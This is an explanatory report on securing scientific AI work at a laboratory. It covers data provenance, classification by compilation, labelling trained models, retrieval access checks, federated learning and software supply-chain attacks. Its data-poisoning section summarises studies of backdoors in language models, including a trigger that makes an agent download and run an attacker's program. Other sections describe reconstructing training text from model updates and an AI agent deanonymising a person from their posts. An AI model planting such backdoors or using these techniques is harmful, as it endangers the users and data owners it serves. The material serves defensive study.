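A dataset's origin record, or provenance, stays with it for as long as anyone uses it. For the x-ray images, the record would list the instrument, the date, the owner, the terms of use, the label, and the person who chose the label and the guidance they used. It would also include a digital fingerprint of each file, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single byte. A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the one the owner sent, but not that the owner's measurements were right.

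People have to update the record as they process the data. If a scientist filters the images, merges them with the alloy tests and uses a model to generate extra examples, the record for the new dataset should list all the source datasets and what the scientist did to them. The Department of Energy's policy *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes users accountable for documenting such sources and transformations. But it exempts basic and applied research and national security systems, so it applies more clearly to the laboratory's office chatbot than to its computing cluster.

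If the company discovers that one of its furnaces gave false temperatures for a year, the steward can use the records to list every dataset and model that used those results. When data must be deleted, the log of past jobs shows where copies went, including checkpoints and search indexes the owner may never have heard of. Removing data from a finished model is much harder, and the only sure method is to train it again without them. If the original run took the whole cluster three days, repeating it would cost $576,000 in computing time. The agreement with each owner should therefore specify, before training starts, whether the laboratory must retrain a model if the owner withdraws a dataset.

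### Harmless files that add up to a secret

Classification by compilation is the rule that individually harmless items may be secret when combined. For example, a bakery that guards its ginger biscuit recipe might receive 1,000 deliveries a year, each with a note recording one ingredient and its weight. No single note reveals the recipe. But someone with all the notes could add up 300 tonnes of flour, 100 of sugar and 20 of ginger, and learn that the recipe uses them in the ratio 15 to 5 to 1.

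Holding back a few notes wouldn't help much, because a few hundred chosen at random would give roughly the same ratio. Compilation is therefore awkward to control with labels on individual files, since each note is properly "open" but the totals reveal the secret.

US nuclear regulation distinguishes two related problems, compilation and association. Compilation involves many, often similar, items whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds something sensitive. Association involves a few different facts that together make a classified statement. For example, a bakery's memo might say that its recipe will change when a new ginger supplier starts, and an invoice might show that the supplier starts in March, which together reveal when the recipe will change. A person trained as a classifier can rule on a compilation if written guidance covers it. Otherwise, the Director of Classification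 decides. A document classified by compilation may not carry markings on individual paragraphs, because they would suggest that a reader could safely extract some of them.

Reviewers could manage the risk of combining files when a person had to collect them and notice the pattern. A collection of 10,000 files contains about 50 million pairs, too many for any reviewer, and for most intruders, to check. A search tool with a language model removes much of that protection. An employee can ask how much ginger goes into a biscuit and get an answer drawn from hundreds of notes, without intending to learn a secret. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a privacy study, describes an AI agent working this way on a person's social media posts. The agent connects a screenshot of an acceptance email with the name masked, a remark about food near a campus and a conference's public list of papers to narrow down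 who the person is, an inference that none of the sources contains.

DOE's policy on generative AI requires staff to make sure that their prompts, individually and together, respect the limits of the tool they are using. But a user would struggle to judge a month's prompts together, so the example laboratory would do better to review the collection before anyone can search it. A classification officer can write 50 questions that nobody should be able to answer from the combined data, and staff can try them on a copy of the search tool on the classified side. That number is manageable, but the officer has to think of the right questions.

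### The label of a trained model

No public US rule appears to state what label a model should carry if the laboratory trains it on open images, the company's alloy tests and a few secret reports.

Existing rules only partly settle how to label a trained model. The eCFR defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, which would include model weights if the model can be made to disclose a secret. DOE's policy on generative AI requires staff to follow the markings on any data they use for training, but it does not assign a label to the trained model. On a cautious reading, a model trained on mixed data takes the strictest label of anything in that data, as does a model trained only on secrets.

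Under the cautious rule, one secret report among a million open files would make the whole model unavailable to nearly all of the cluster's users, and the nuclear regulation forbids officials to restrict information unduly by giving it too high a level. Developers may propose testing the model instead and releasing it if it discloses nothing, but such tests can't rule out a leak. If a model reveals a fact once in 10,000 attempts, testers who try 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90 percent of the time. The cautious rule is better for Restricted Data because a release is permanent. For proprietary data, the company can decide whether to accept the risk.

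A label can also be too low. A blogger at Canisius University considers a model that holds only Secret data but combines them into a Top Secret conclusion, which is another case of compilation. On the blogger's reasoning, the model itself would then be Top Secret, and its operators would have to take it offline and begin cleaning the machines.

The question has become more pressing because governments want to train AI models on classified data as well as search it. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models could process such data but not be trained on it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. He was less worried about a public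 leak than about a whole department sharing one model, where some users lack clearance for the training data that others supplied.

In June 2026, President Trump replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security and its guidance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders defence, intelligence and energy officials to set up data and model exchanges accessible from several enclaves. A model that moves between enclaves needs an agreed label, but the public text doesn't define one. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both due by early September, which may define the label.

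The example laboratory can avoid most of the problem by not training on mixed datasets. It can train a general model on open data and copy it into the classified enclave, where staff train the copy further on secret reports. The original keeps its open label, and the copy stays in the enclave. Mehta's worry still applies inside the enclave if staff there have different permissions. In that case, the laboratory could leave the most sensitive reports out of training and let the model look them up only when an authorised person asks.

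### Checking labels when someone asks a question

Language models usually look up information through retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives them to the language model, which uses them to write an answer.

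*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) describes an early design that limits this search by the user's role and clearance level. The check has to apply to passages rather than topics because information on one topic can have different classifications. In the paper's example, a fighter jet's size might be unclassified while details of its radar-absorbing paint are classified at NATO's highest level. If the software removes forbidden passages before the model sees them, the model can't repeat them, whereas software that screens only the finished answer has to recognise secrets the model may have reworded.

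The check depends on every passage still having its label, and labels get lost easily. If the chemist copies a restricted file into her own folder, the copy may take on that folder's permissions while the label stays behind in the catalogue. Indexing software often runs under an account that can read everything, so a careless setup makes the whole collection available to anyone who can search it. The embeddings also need protection, because researchers have reconstructed much of the original text from embeddings alone. Summaries are perhaps the most common gap. Polygraf AI's *How to Build a Data Classification Policy for AI Systems* argues that most policies ignore material that AI derives from other files, which therefore ends up unclassified by default. The company has a product to sell, but the argument is sound even without the company's data.

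An obvious fix is to give every copy, embedding and summary the strictest label of its sources, and to allow only a person to lower that label. Labels then become stricter as files are combined. If an assistant reads 20 files for each answer and one file in 100 is restricted, about 18 percent of its answers will be restricted, including many that used nothing sensitive. Some users will retype the answers to avoid the label. The laboratory can reduce this by having the assistant search open files first and ask the user before it opens anything stricter.

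None of this stops compilation, because each of the bakery's notes would pass the check on its own. With a limit of 50 notes a day, one person would need 20 days to collect the full set, but 20 colleagues could collect it in a day, and a partial set is nearly as good. A limit is less useful than a record of everything each project has retrieved, which security staff compare with the officer's list of questions.

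### Data poisoning

Labels help protect data from unauthorised readers. Data also needs protection from poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the material that a model learns from. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of these attacks. Some use mislabelled examples to make a model worse in general. Others install a backdoor, here meaning a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A backdoored model does well on ordinary tests, so its owners have little reason to suspect it.

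Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make poisoning harder as models grew. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each size normally got 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

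The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The team measured its effect by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text, and the perplexity of the poisoned models' output rose by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

The pattern also held when the team resumed training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and tried to make it switch from English to German. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The same was true of fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

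Gibberish is a mild outcome, though, and the largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies apply before release. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in their experiments, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

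A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then trained the models further, using only clean data, to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent did so at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle-sized agent and 13.1 percent for the smallest. Poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on tests of general ability.

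Hu and colleagues' result settles the doubt about later training, at least for models of this size, but it suggests that making a model take a harmful action requires far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish. The 0.1 percent they poisoned amounts to roughly 500,000 documents. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5 percent, and it fell to 1.4 percent in a single run when they cut the poison to 2,500 documents. They did not try the more effective trigger at that level. Nobody has shown that the few hundred documents that are enough for some attacks are also enough for the worst ones.

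#### What defenders have tried

A small number of poisoned documents is hard to find by sampling. If there are 250 among 100 million, a random 1 percent sample has a 92 percent chance of including at least one, but reviewers would have to read a million documents and recognise the poisoned ones. According to *GradSentry* (2026), many automatic filters look for groups of examples that stand apart from the rest, which works poorly when the poisoned group is tiny. Hu and colleagues add that poison can read like ordinary prose, so a filter would need to catch nearly all of it.

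Another approach is to have a language model rewrite the training text, which tends to destroy whatever an attacker planted. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that such a defence improved safety against backdoors by 58.8 percent on average and made the whole process take 38.5 percent longer. It reports that a competing defence, which runs while the finished model is answering, improved safety by 34.3 percent and made the process take 619 percent longer. These tests involved fine-tuning on text. Rewriting is a poor fit for the example laboratory because its tables of measurements should not be rephrased.

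Staff can also examine a model after training. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 deliberately poisoned models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on which developers can test whether their methods recover the hidden trigger. Some of the models could be detected because they scored very differently on tests of truthfulness or became easier to persuade to give harmful answers. Checking for these changes is a useful addition to the tests of general ability that missed Hu and colleagues' backdoors, but it won't expose every poisoned model.

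Most of this research is about text from the open web. The laboratory's four datasets are harder to tamper with because they come from known owners, so an attacker would have to break into one of four institutions or corrupt someone there. Fingerprints would reveal any change made after the data left the owner. To find numbers that were false from the start, the steward can compare repeated measurements and check results against known physical constants. The laboratory could also train five small test models, one on all the data and four that each leave out one institution's data. If the model does better on a trusted set of measurements without the company's data, someone should check that data. The five runs would cost $6,400 at 640 processor-hours each.

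That comparison would not find a backdoor, because the trusted measurements would not contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controlling both a model's data sources and what the model can do once it is running. An agent built on the laboratory's model should have the same narrow permissions as the chemist's agent, and a person should approve any command that would download and run new code.

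## Training a model across sites without pooling the data

Suppose the company, the university and the older government laboratory all have alloy tests and want one model that predicts how strong a new alloy will be, but the company will never let its tests leave its own computers. With federated learning, the example laboratory can send the model to each owner, and the owners train it where the data are.

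### One round of training

Google researchers published the standard algorithm, federated averaging, in 2017. It repeats four steps, which together make up a round:

1. The server sends the current model to every site.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps.
3. Each site returns an update, which is its changed weights or just the difference from the version it received, along with the number of examples it used.
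4. The server averages the updates, gives sites with more data more influence, and starts the next round with the result.

For each weight in the model, the rule in step 4 is

new *w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*w*ₖ) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ),

where *k* is the number of sites, *w*₁ is the first site's value for the weight and *n*₁ is its number of examples. If the university has 1,000 tests, the government laboratory 2,000 and the company 7,000, and they return 0.10, 0.40 and 0.60, the new weight is 0.51. A plain average would be 0.37.

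*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's system, in which the server picks 1.3 times as many participants as it needs so that training can continue if some drop out. A group of three laboratories has no extra participants to pick.

The alloy test data stay at the sites that hold them. Each round, the sites send out model updates and example counts, and every site receives a full copy of the model, so poor security at any one site could expose the whole model.

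### What updates reveal

Each site computes its update from its own examples, so the update contains information about them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple case. Many language models have some weights that each correspond to a single word and change only if that word occurs in the training text, so anyone who can read the update can list the words in that text.

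*SOMP* (2026) recounts that in 2019 researchers showed a server could reconstruct training data from gradients, the calculated changes that make up an update, without breaking any rules. Images were easier to reconstruct than text, because a picture with slightly wrong pixels is still recognisable. By 2024 the best method for text could recover up to 128 sentences from one site's update, but it failed once the text had about as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. The hidden dimension is the length of the list of numbers the model uses to represent each token, which is 768 in a small model and 4,096 in one with 6 billion parameters.

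The newest attack works beyond that limit, and the attacker is another participant instead of the server. The attacker needs only the averaged model that every site receives. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues tested the attack on models of 160 million to 6 billion parameters, using emails, film reviews and medical text. They recovered up to 80.2 percent of the other sites' sentences word for word, from averages covering up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension.

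The result is serious, but the full method works only on models with one particular internal design, and a reduced version was less precise on others. Recovery also fell towards zero as the average covered more text, up to 65,536 tokens in the largest test. A round on a supercomputer covers millions of tokens, so this method would probably recover nothing from it. A few small sites that each fine-tune on a few dozen short records are much closer to the test conditions.

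Researchers disagree about how worried to be. *Hear No Evil* (2025) examined attacks in which a dishonest server tampers with the model it sends out, and found that they depend on outdated image-model components and on sites taking a single training step per round, which rarely happens in practice. But Shrikanth and colleagues' recovery rate did not change across 20 combinations of step counts and learning rates, so sites that train on text should not rely on extra steps for protection. *TIGER* (2026) found that older attacks often fail on compressed or noisy updates because the attacks are fragile, so these updates may look safer than they are.

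### Adding up numbers without seeing them

With plain federated averaging, the server receives every site's update separately. Secure aggregation reveals only the total to the server. Suppose three sites' updates to one weight, already multiplied by their example counts, are 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret number, called a mask. One site adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

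| Site | True value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 4 | +5 (shared with the government laboratory), +2 (shared with the company) | 11 |
| Government laboratory | 7 | −5 (shared with the university), +3 (shared with the company) | 5 |
| Company | 1 | −2 (shared with the university), −3 (shared with the government laboratory) | −4 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server adds 11, 5 and −4 and gets the correct total, 12, because the masks cancel. Real masks are random numbers from a very large range, and the arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so each message on its own looks random.

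If a site drops out, the total is wrong because the masks it shares with the other sites no longer cancel. If the company's network fails, for example, the server adds 11 and 5 and gets 16, although the true total of the other two sites is 11. The extra 5 comes from the company's two shared masks. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol has each site split its secrets into pieces and give them to the others beforehand, so that the remaining sites can rebuild the missing masks. But a server could falsely report that the company had dropped out, collect its masks and unmask the −4 it had sent. To prevent this, each site adds a second, private mask, and the others will help remove either the company's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

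Masking adds little data traffic or computation when only a few laboratories train a model together. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that 1,024 participants would each send 1.73 times as much data with masking as without it. By the same formula, four laboratories training a large model would each send only about 1.13 times as much. *LightSecAgg* (2021) notes that the server's work to rebuild masks can grow with the square of the number of participants, which is a problem with thousands of phones but not with four laboratories.

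Secure aggregation offers little protection when there are few sites. If the university and the government laboratory share their values, they can subtract 4 and 7 from the total of 12 and learn that the company's value is 1. With only two participants, each can always work out the other's value. Secure aggregation also does not prevent Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, which starts from the average that everyone is supposed to see. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) notes that it does not stop a dishonest server from altering the finished model either. Cryptographic checks on the server exist, but they still take a lot of computing resources for models with billions of parameters.

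Two alternatives, homomorphic encryption and secure hardware, can hide model updates from the server's operator but require the sites to trust another party. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains that homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted updates without decrypting them, but someone else must hold the key and not collude with the server. With secure hardware, the sites must trust the chip's manufacturer.

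### Hiding any single record with noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record, from the updates or from the finished model. Take two datasets that differ in a single alloy test. A training method *M*, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

P[*M*(first dataset) is in *E*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(second dataset) is in *E*] + δ,

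and the same holds with the datasets swapped. With ε = 0.5, including one particular test can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, plus the small allowance δ. An attacker who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that test was in the data.

The usual way to meet this condition is to add noise from a bell curve, the Gaussian distribution, to every number released. The classical rule for the noise's standard deviation σ, which holds for ε between 0 and 1, is

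σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε.

Here Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the released list of numbers. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, 1.25 ÷ δ is 125,000, which has a natural logarithm of about 11.7. The square root of twice that is about 4.84, and dividing by 0.5 gives noise of about 9.7 times the sensitivity for one release. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that this rule adds more noise than necessary and that an exact calculation removes at least a third of the variance.

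Each training round releases new information about the same records, and the privacy losses add up. To keep the same overall guarantee, the noise in each round must grow with the square root of the number of rounds. With 8 rounds, the noise in each round must be about 27 times the sensitivity, and with 100 rounds it must be about 97 times.

Sites limit the sensitivity by clipping, which shrinks any record's contribution that exceeds a fixed size. Clipping alone does not hide anything. In one of Shrikanth and colleagues' tests, the attack recovered 100 of 128 sentences with or without clipping, while every noise level they tried cut exact recovery to zero.

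The noise harms large models most. Suppose the server averages clipped contributions from 10,000 records, each with a total length of at most 1. One release with ε = 0.5 adds noise of only about 0.001 to each weight. But across a billion weights, these errors have a combined length of about 31, while the useful part of the update has a length of at most 1. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* recommends training on public data first, without noise, and adding noise only when fine-tuning on the private data. It cites work in which language models trained this way were nearly as accurate as models trained without noise.

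Each site can add a share of the noise to its update before sending it, which protects the records even from a malicious server. But sites often want different levels of protection, and applying the strictest level to all of them makes the model less accurate than it needs to be. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) instead group sites with similar requirements and set the noise for each group.

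For a site with controlled materials, the main weakness of differential privacy is that it usually protects single records, while a secret may be spread across many. In the bakery example, it would hide any one delivery note but not the recipe, because the ratio of flour to sugar to ginger is the sort of pattern a model is supposed to learn. A laboratory should not treat differential privacy as an answer to classification by compilation. A partner who promises it should at least have to state ε, δ and what counts as one record. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) covers how to judge such promises.

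### When a site sends a bad update

Federated learning also lets every participant change the shared model. If an intruder at the university changes its update from 4 to 400, the average of the three values rises from 4 to 136. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that, with simple averaging, a single update of unlimited size can destroy a model. Faulty hardware can have the same effect.

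A server that sees the separate updates can defend against bad sites by using the median, which moves only from 4 to 7 in this example. It can also drop the highest and lowest values before averaging, or pick the update closest to its neighbours. These methods, known as robust aggregation, have mathematical guarantees as long as the fraction of bad sites stays below a certain limit, and one bad site among three is already a third of the group.

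How well the defences work depends on the method and the data. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes weak methods, which offer only loose guarantees, from strong ones, whose guarantees do not loosen as the model grows. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports that one strong method nullified many existing attacks with only a marginal loss of accuracy. But *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) points out that some methods do worse when the sites' data differ. Such differences are normal between laboratories. If only the company tests titanium, its honest updates may look like an attack. If the server discards them, the model learns nothing from the titanium tests, which were the reason for inviting the company.

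Secure aggregation prevents all of these checks. The server would receive three random-looking masked numbers and a total of 408. The total might look suspicious, but the server could not tell which site was responsible. A careful attacker would choose a smaller change that left the total looking normal. *Giskard* (2026) describes robustness and privacy as fundamentally in tension, because robust methods have to inspect and compare the individual updates that privacy methods hide. It also cites proofs that simple combinations of robust averaging with noise added at each site can't deliver full privacy, robustness and accuracy together. Some newer designs compare the updates while keeping them hidden. *RAIN* (2026), for example, splits the work between two servers.

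The university's data may also contain poisoned records, and nobody outside the university can look for them. The laboratory can still use the test from the previous section, which leaves out one owner's data at a time, if the server can leave out one site's updates. Under secure aggregation, the server would have to rerun the training without that site.

When a few known institutions have contracts with each other, it is probably better to let one trusted server see each site's updates. Staff can run the server in the restricted enclave, compare the updates each round and delete them afterwards. The sites can still add noise to protect individual records, but too much noise would also hide a bad update. Secure aggregation makes more sense when there are dozens of sites, or when the owners distrust the server's operator more than they distrust each other.

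### Trials between laboratories

The largest public trial in the United States used Advanced Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning (APPFL), open-source software whose development Argonne National Laboratory leads. *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which connected two supercomputers at Argonne with one at Oak Ridge and one at Berkeley and used more than 1,700 GPUs in all. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an open language model, on 3.3 million chemistry questions and answers, and gave each machine a different type of problem.

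After eight rounds of roughly 40 minutes each, the model's loss, a measure of its errors on test questions, had fallen from 1.39 to 0.37. The shared model beat every site's own version throughout. The trial shows that federation worked, but Li and colleagues did not train a model on the pooled data for comparison, so they could not measure how much federation reduced accuracy.

Waiting was the main overhead. Large jobs on one of the Argonne machines typically queue for more than 100 hours, so the team had to reserve all four machines for the same time, which it does not consider practical for routine use. *FedQueue* (Li, Dey and colleagues, 2026) then tested a method on two computers per site with ordinary queues. The method predicts each site's wait, gives less work to sites it expects to start late, and gives late updates less weight. After 17,000 seconds, its loss was 0.366, compared with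 0.455 for plain federated averaging.

The three US weapons laboratories have run their own trial, which does include a pooled comparison, though only for time. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore exchanged model weights under a memorandum of understanding and kept their datasets apart, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025). For a test of speed, they split 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers three ways. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, gives the training times in hours:

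| Model size (parameters) | All data on one machine | Sandia's third only | All three laboratories, federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 7 | 11 |
| 8 billion | 45 | 15 | 28 |
| 70 billion | 38 | 12 | Unfinished |

The 70-billion-parameter runs used many more processors, so the rows are not comparable. The 8-billion-parameter model would have taken about 15 hours if the three machines had shared the work perfectly. The extra 13 hours went to coordination and some queueing. Federated training was still faster than training on one machine, but only because it used three. Carlson's slides do not compare the accuracy of the federated and pooled models, although the team chose public data partly to make that comparison possible.

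Federation can also move more data than pooling would. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabytes. Sending it to three sites and back for eight rounds transfers 768 gigabytes, about 100 times the size of the text in the weapons laboratories' test. With hundreds of terabytes of x-ray images, federation would move less data than pooling.

These trials are better evidence about engineering than about security. Nobody attacked the systems, and the published results do not measure what the model updates leaked. The weapons laboratories want to train on classified data eventually and are still studying how to keep a model from memorising it. Federated training would not lower the classification of such a model, so sites would have to send its weights over classified links.

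The trials did expose some practical security problems. Some facilities don't let an outside institution's login start jobs or transfers. Li, Li and colleagues list this as an obstacle, but it also limits what a thief could do with one stolen account. On the American Science Cloud, Li and colleagues found that existing login tokens could control who joins a federation, but that nobody can see a whole training run because each facility monitors only its own jobs. If the model went wrong partway through training, investigators would have to piece together the cause from several sets of records. Li and colleagues therefore propose a common log format that includes which site sent which update.

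### When pooling is the better choice

If the owners are willing and legally allowed to share their data, the example laboratory should usually pool the data in its restricted enclave. The steward can then check the files directly, every training method is available, and no model updates travel between sites. Any noise is also simpler to add, because one server can do it during training.

Pooling creates another copy of each dataset. Suppose every site, including the enclave, has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year. A dataset that stays with its owner has a 2 percent risk of exposure, and a second copy in the enclave raises that to about 4 percent. Pooling lowers the risk to the model, which is 2 percent if the model exists only in the enclave but about 8 percent if it also sits at the three owners' sites. Pooling therefore suits a project whose model is more sensitive than its data,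 and federation suits one whose data are the greater concern.

Federated training is the better choice when the law or a contract forbids moving the data, or when the data are too large to copy. Each site needs enough processors and staff to train for weeks, which rules out many small institutions. It works best when each site has a large dataset and the partners know each other well enough to investigate a bad model update together.

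The alloy project has only one reluctant owner, so a mixed arrangement would be simpler than a three-way federation. The laboratory could pool the other two owners' tests in the enclave, train the model there and, if those owners agree, give a copy to the company. The company could train its copy further on its own data and keep the result. Nothing learned from the company's tests would leave its computers, so the other partners would not benefit from them.

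## Vetting outside software and AI models

Every site in a federated project has to run compatible software, so the alloy project would put much of the same outside code on computers at the laboratory, the university and the company. Attackers who tamper with one widely used package could reach all three without attacking any directly. The software supply chain is everyone and everything that outside code passes through before it runs on a site's machines, including the developers, their accounts, the computers that build each release and the public servers that distribute it.

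### The layers under one training job

The chemist's training script may be only a few hundred lines long, but it depends on several layers of other people's software.

| Layer | What it does | Usual maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and communication libraries | Let programs use the GPUs and the fast network | Hardware vendors |
| Containers | Pack a program with the libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine | Site staff, vendors, users or strangers who publish them |
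| AI frameworks, such as PyTorch | Calculate and apply the changes to a model's weights | Open-source projects, often with large companies' help |
| Scientific libraries | Read instrument files, solve equations | Universities, laboratories and volunteers |
| Model files | Hold the weights of a model that someone else trained | AI companies and individual researchers |
| Agent tools | Connect an AI agent to files, databases and other programs | AI companies, start-ups and individual developers |

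Guo and colleagues sort an HPC system's software by who maintains it, which is more useful for security than sorting it by layer. Vendors supply the low-level tools, and site staff usually build the applications and libraries that most people need. Users write or modify the rest, often recompiling it to run faster, and teams share these programs. User communities generally care more about fixing slowdowns than fixing security flaws, and they do not routinely publish notices of vulnerabilities in their code.

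Programs vary widely in how many dependencies, or other packages, they need to run. Guo and colleagues contrast HDF5, a library for storing scientific data that has seven dependencies, with rminer, a data-mining package that has 150. Suppose attackers have an independent 0.1 percent chance each year of compromising each package. Their chance of compromising at least one of *n* dependencies in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.7 percent for HDF5 and 14 percent for rminer.

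The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and packages are not independent, because one volunteer may maintain ten of them. Shared maintainers make it less likely that a program has any compromised dependency in a given year, but more likely that it has several at once. Even at this low rate, the risk for a whole cluster is high. If the example site's 3,000 users rely on 2,000 different packages, the same formula gives an 86 percent chance of at least one compromised package in a given year, and the site should expect about two.

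Ian Lee, in *The Genesis Mission has a security problem*, calls the supply-chain risk in federal supercomputing severe and poorly understood, and warns that a compromised container could run on sensitive machines. Lee works for a government contractor that would probably benefit from more spending on the problem. The article cites no such incident at a laboratory, but attacks elsewhere make the warning plausible.

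### Attacks through trusted software

The best-known case involved SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program helps organisations monitor their networks. Intruders got into the system that built Orion and added hidden code to updates that the company released from March 2020. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the intruders spied on far fewer, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye exposed the operation in December 2020 after investigating a theft from its own network.

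DOE was one of the victims of the SolarWinds attack. The department said at the time that the malicious code had reached only its business networks and had not affected its national security functions, including NNSA's. SolarWinds had digitally signed the updates that carried the code, as it usually did, so the signatures correctly showed that the updates came from SolarWinds.

The largest known compromise of an AI tool in 2026 involved LiteLLM, an open-source program that gives users one gateway to more than 100 providers of language models. A gateway often holds keys to all the services behind it, which makes it attractive to thieves. In March, a group that researchers call TeamPCP put two malicious versions on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. The attackers got in by tampering with updates to an automated security scanner, according to G DATA's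 *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026) reports that they did not breach LiteLLM's source code repository.

The packages were online for only about 40 minutes. G DATA says hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded them, which looks high. LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week in October, or about 90,000 every 40 minutes, and some of those would have been older versions. The damage was still large. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including Samsung's and Cisco's, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

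In the second attack, on October 21, the attackers used the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers, one to change the release process, another to approve the release and the last to delete the records. Requiring a second person's approval protects against one stolen account but not against several. The attackers had apparently taken the engineers' access tokens from the logs of a LiteLLM installation that the company had left open to the internet. LiteLLM first suspected that they had reached it through a recently patched flaw, whereas The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) attributes the access to a master key that nobody had revoked. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and in ready-made containers for about two and a half hours.

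A laboratory that runs an AI gateway for its scientists should protect the gateway's logs as carefully as passwords. LiteLLM found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes included a user's GitHub token in the text the gateway logged.

Defenders reacted faster in November, when attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. PyPI quarantined the first after 31 minutes and the second after about eight. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* puts the downloads at around 150. The attackers had somehow gained permission to publish under Microsoft's name, and they still had it after the first quarantine. The toolkit worked normally, but hidden code searched for passwords and cloud keys whenever Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit.

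Microsoft closed the project's source repository as a precaution and could not say at the end of November when it would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. A laboratory that had kept its own copy of the source could still build the toolkit without waiting for the repository to reopen.

*Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has tied a surge in poisoned open-source packages to North Korean hackers and warns that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like.

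### From a request to a removal

No single step is enough to vet a new package. When the chemist asks for one, staff can collect it with all its dependencies, check them, test them in isolation and copy them to a mirror, which is a server inside the site from which the whole cluster installs its software.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Internal mirror of approved versions | Bad releases that staff never copied; misspelt or invented package names | Anything malicious that staff approve |
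| Pinned versions, each with its fingerprint | Surprise updates; files that someone has swapped | A version that was malicious from the start; old flaws |
| Signatures | Files that someone altered after the publisher signed them | Attackers inside the publisher's own release system |
| Parts list | Where a bad package is in use, once someone has identified it | Components missing from the list |
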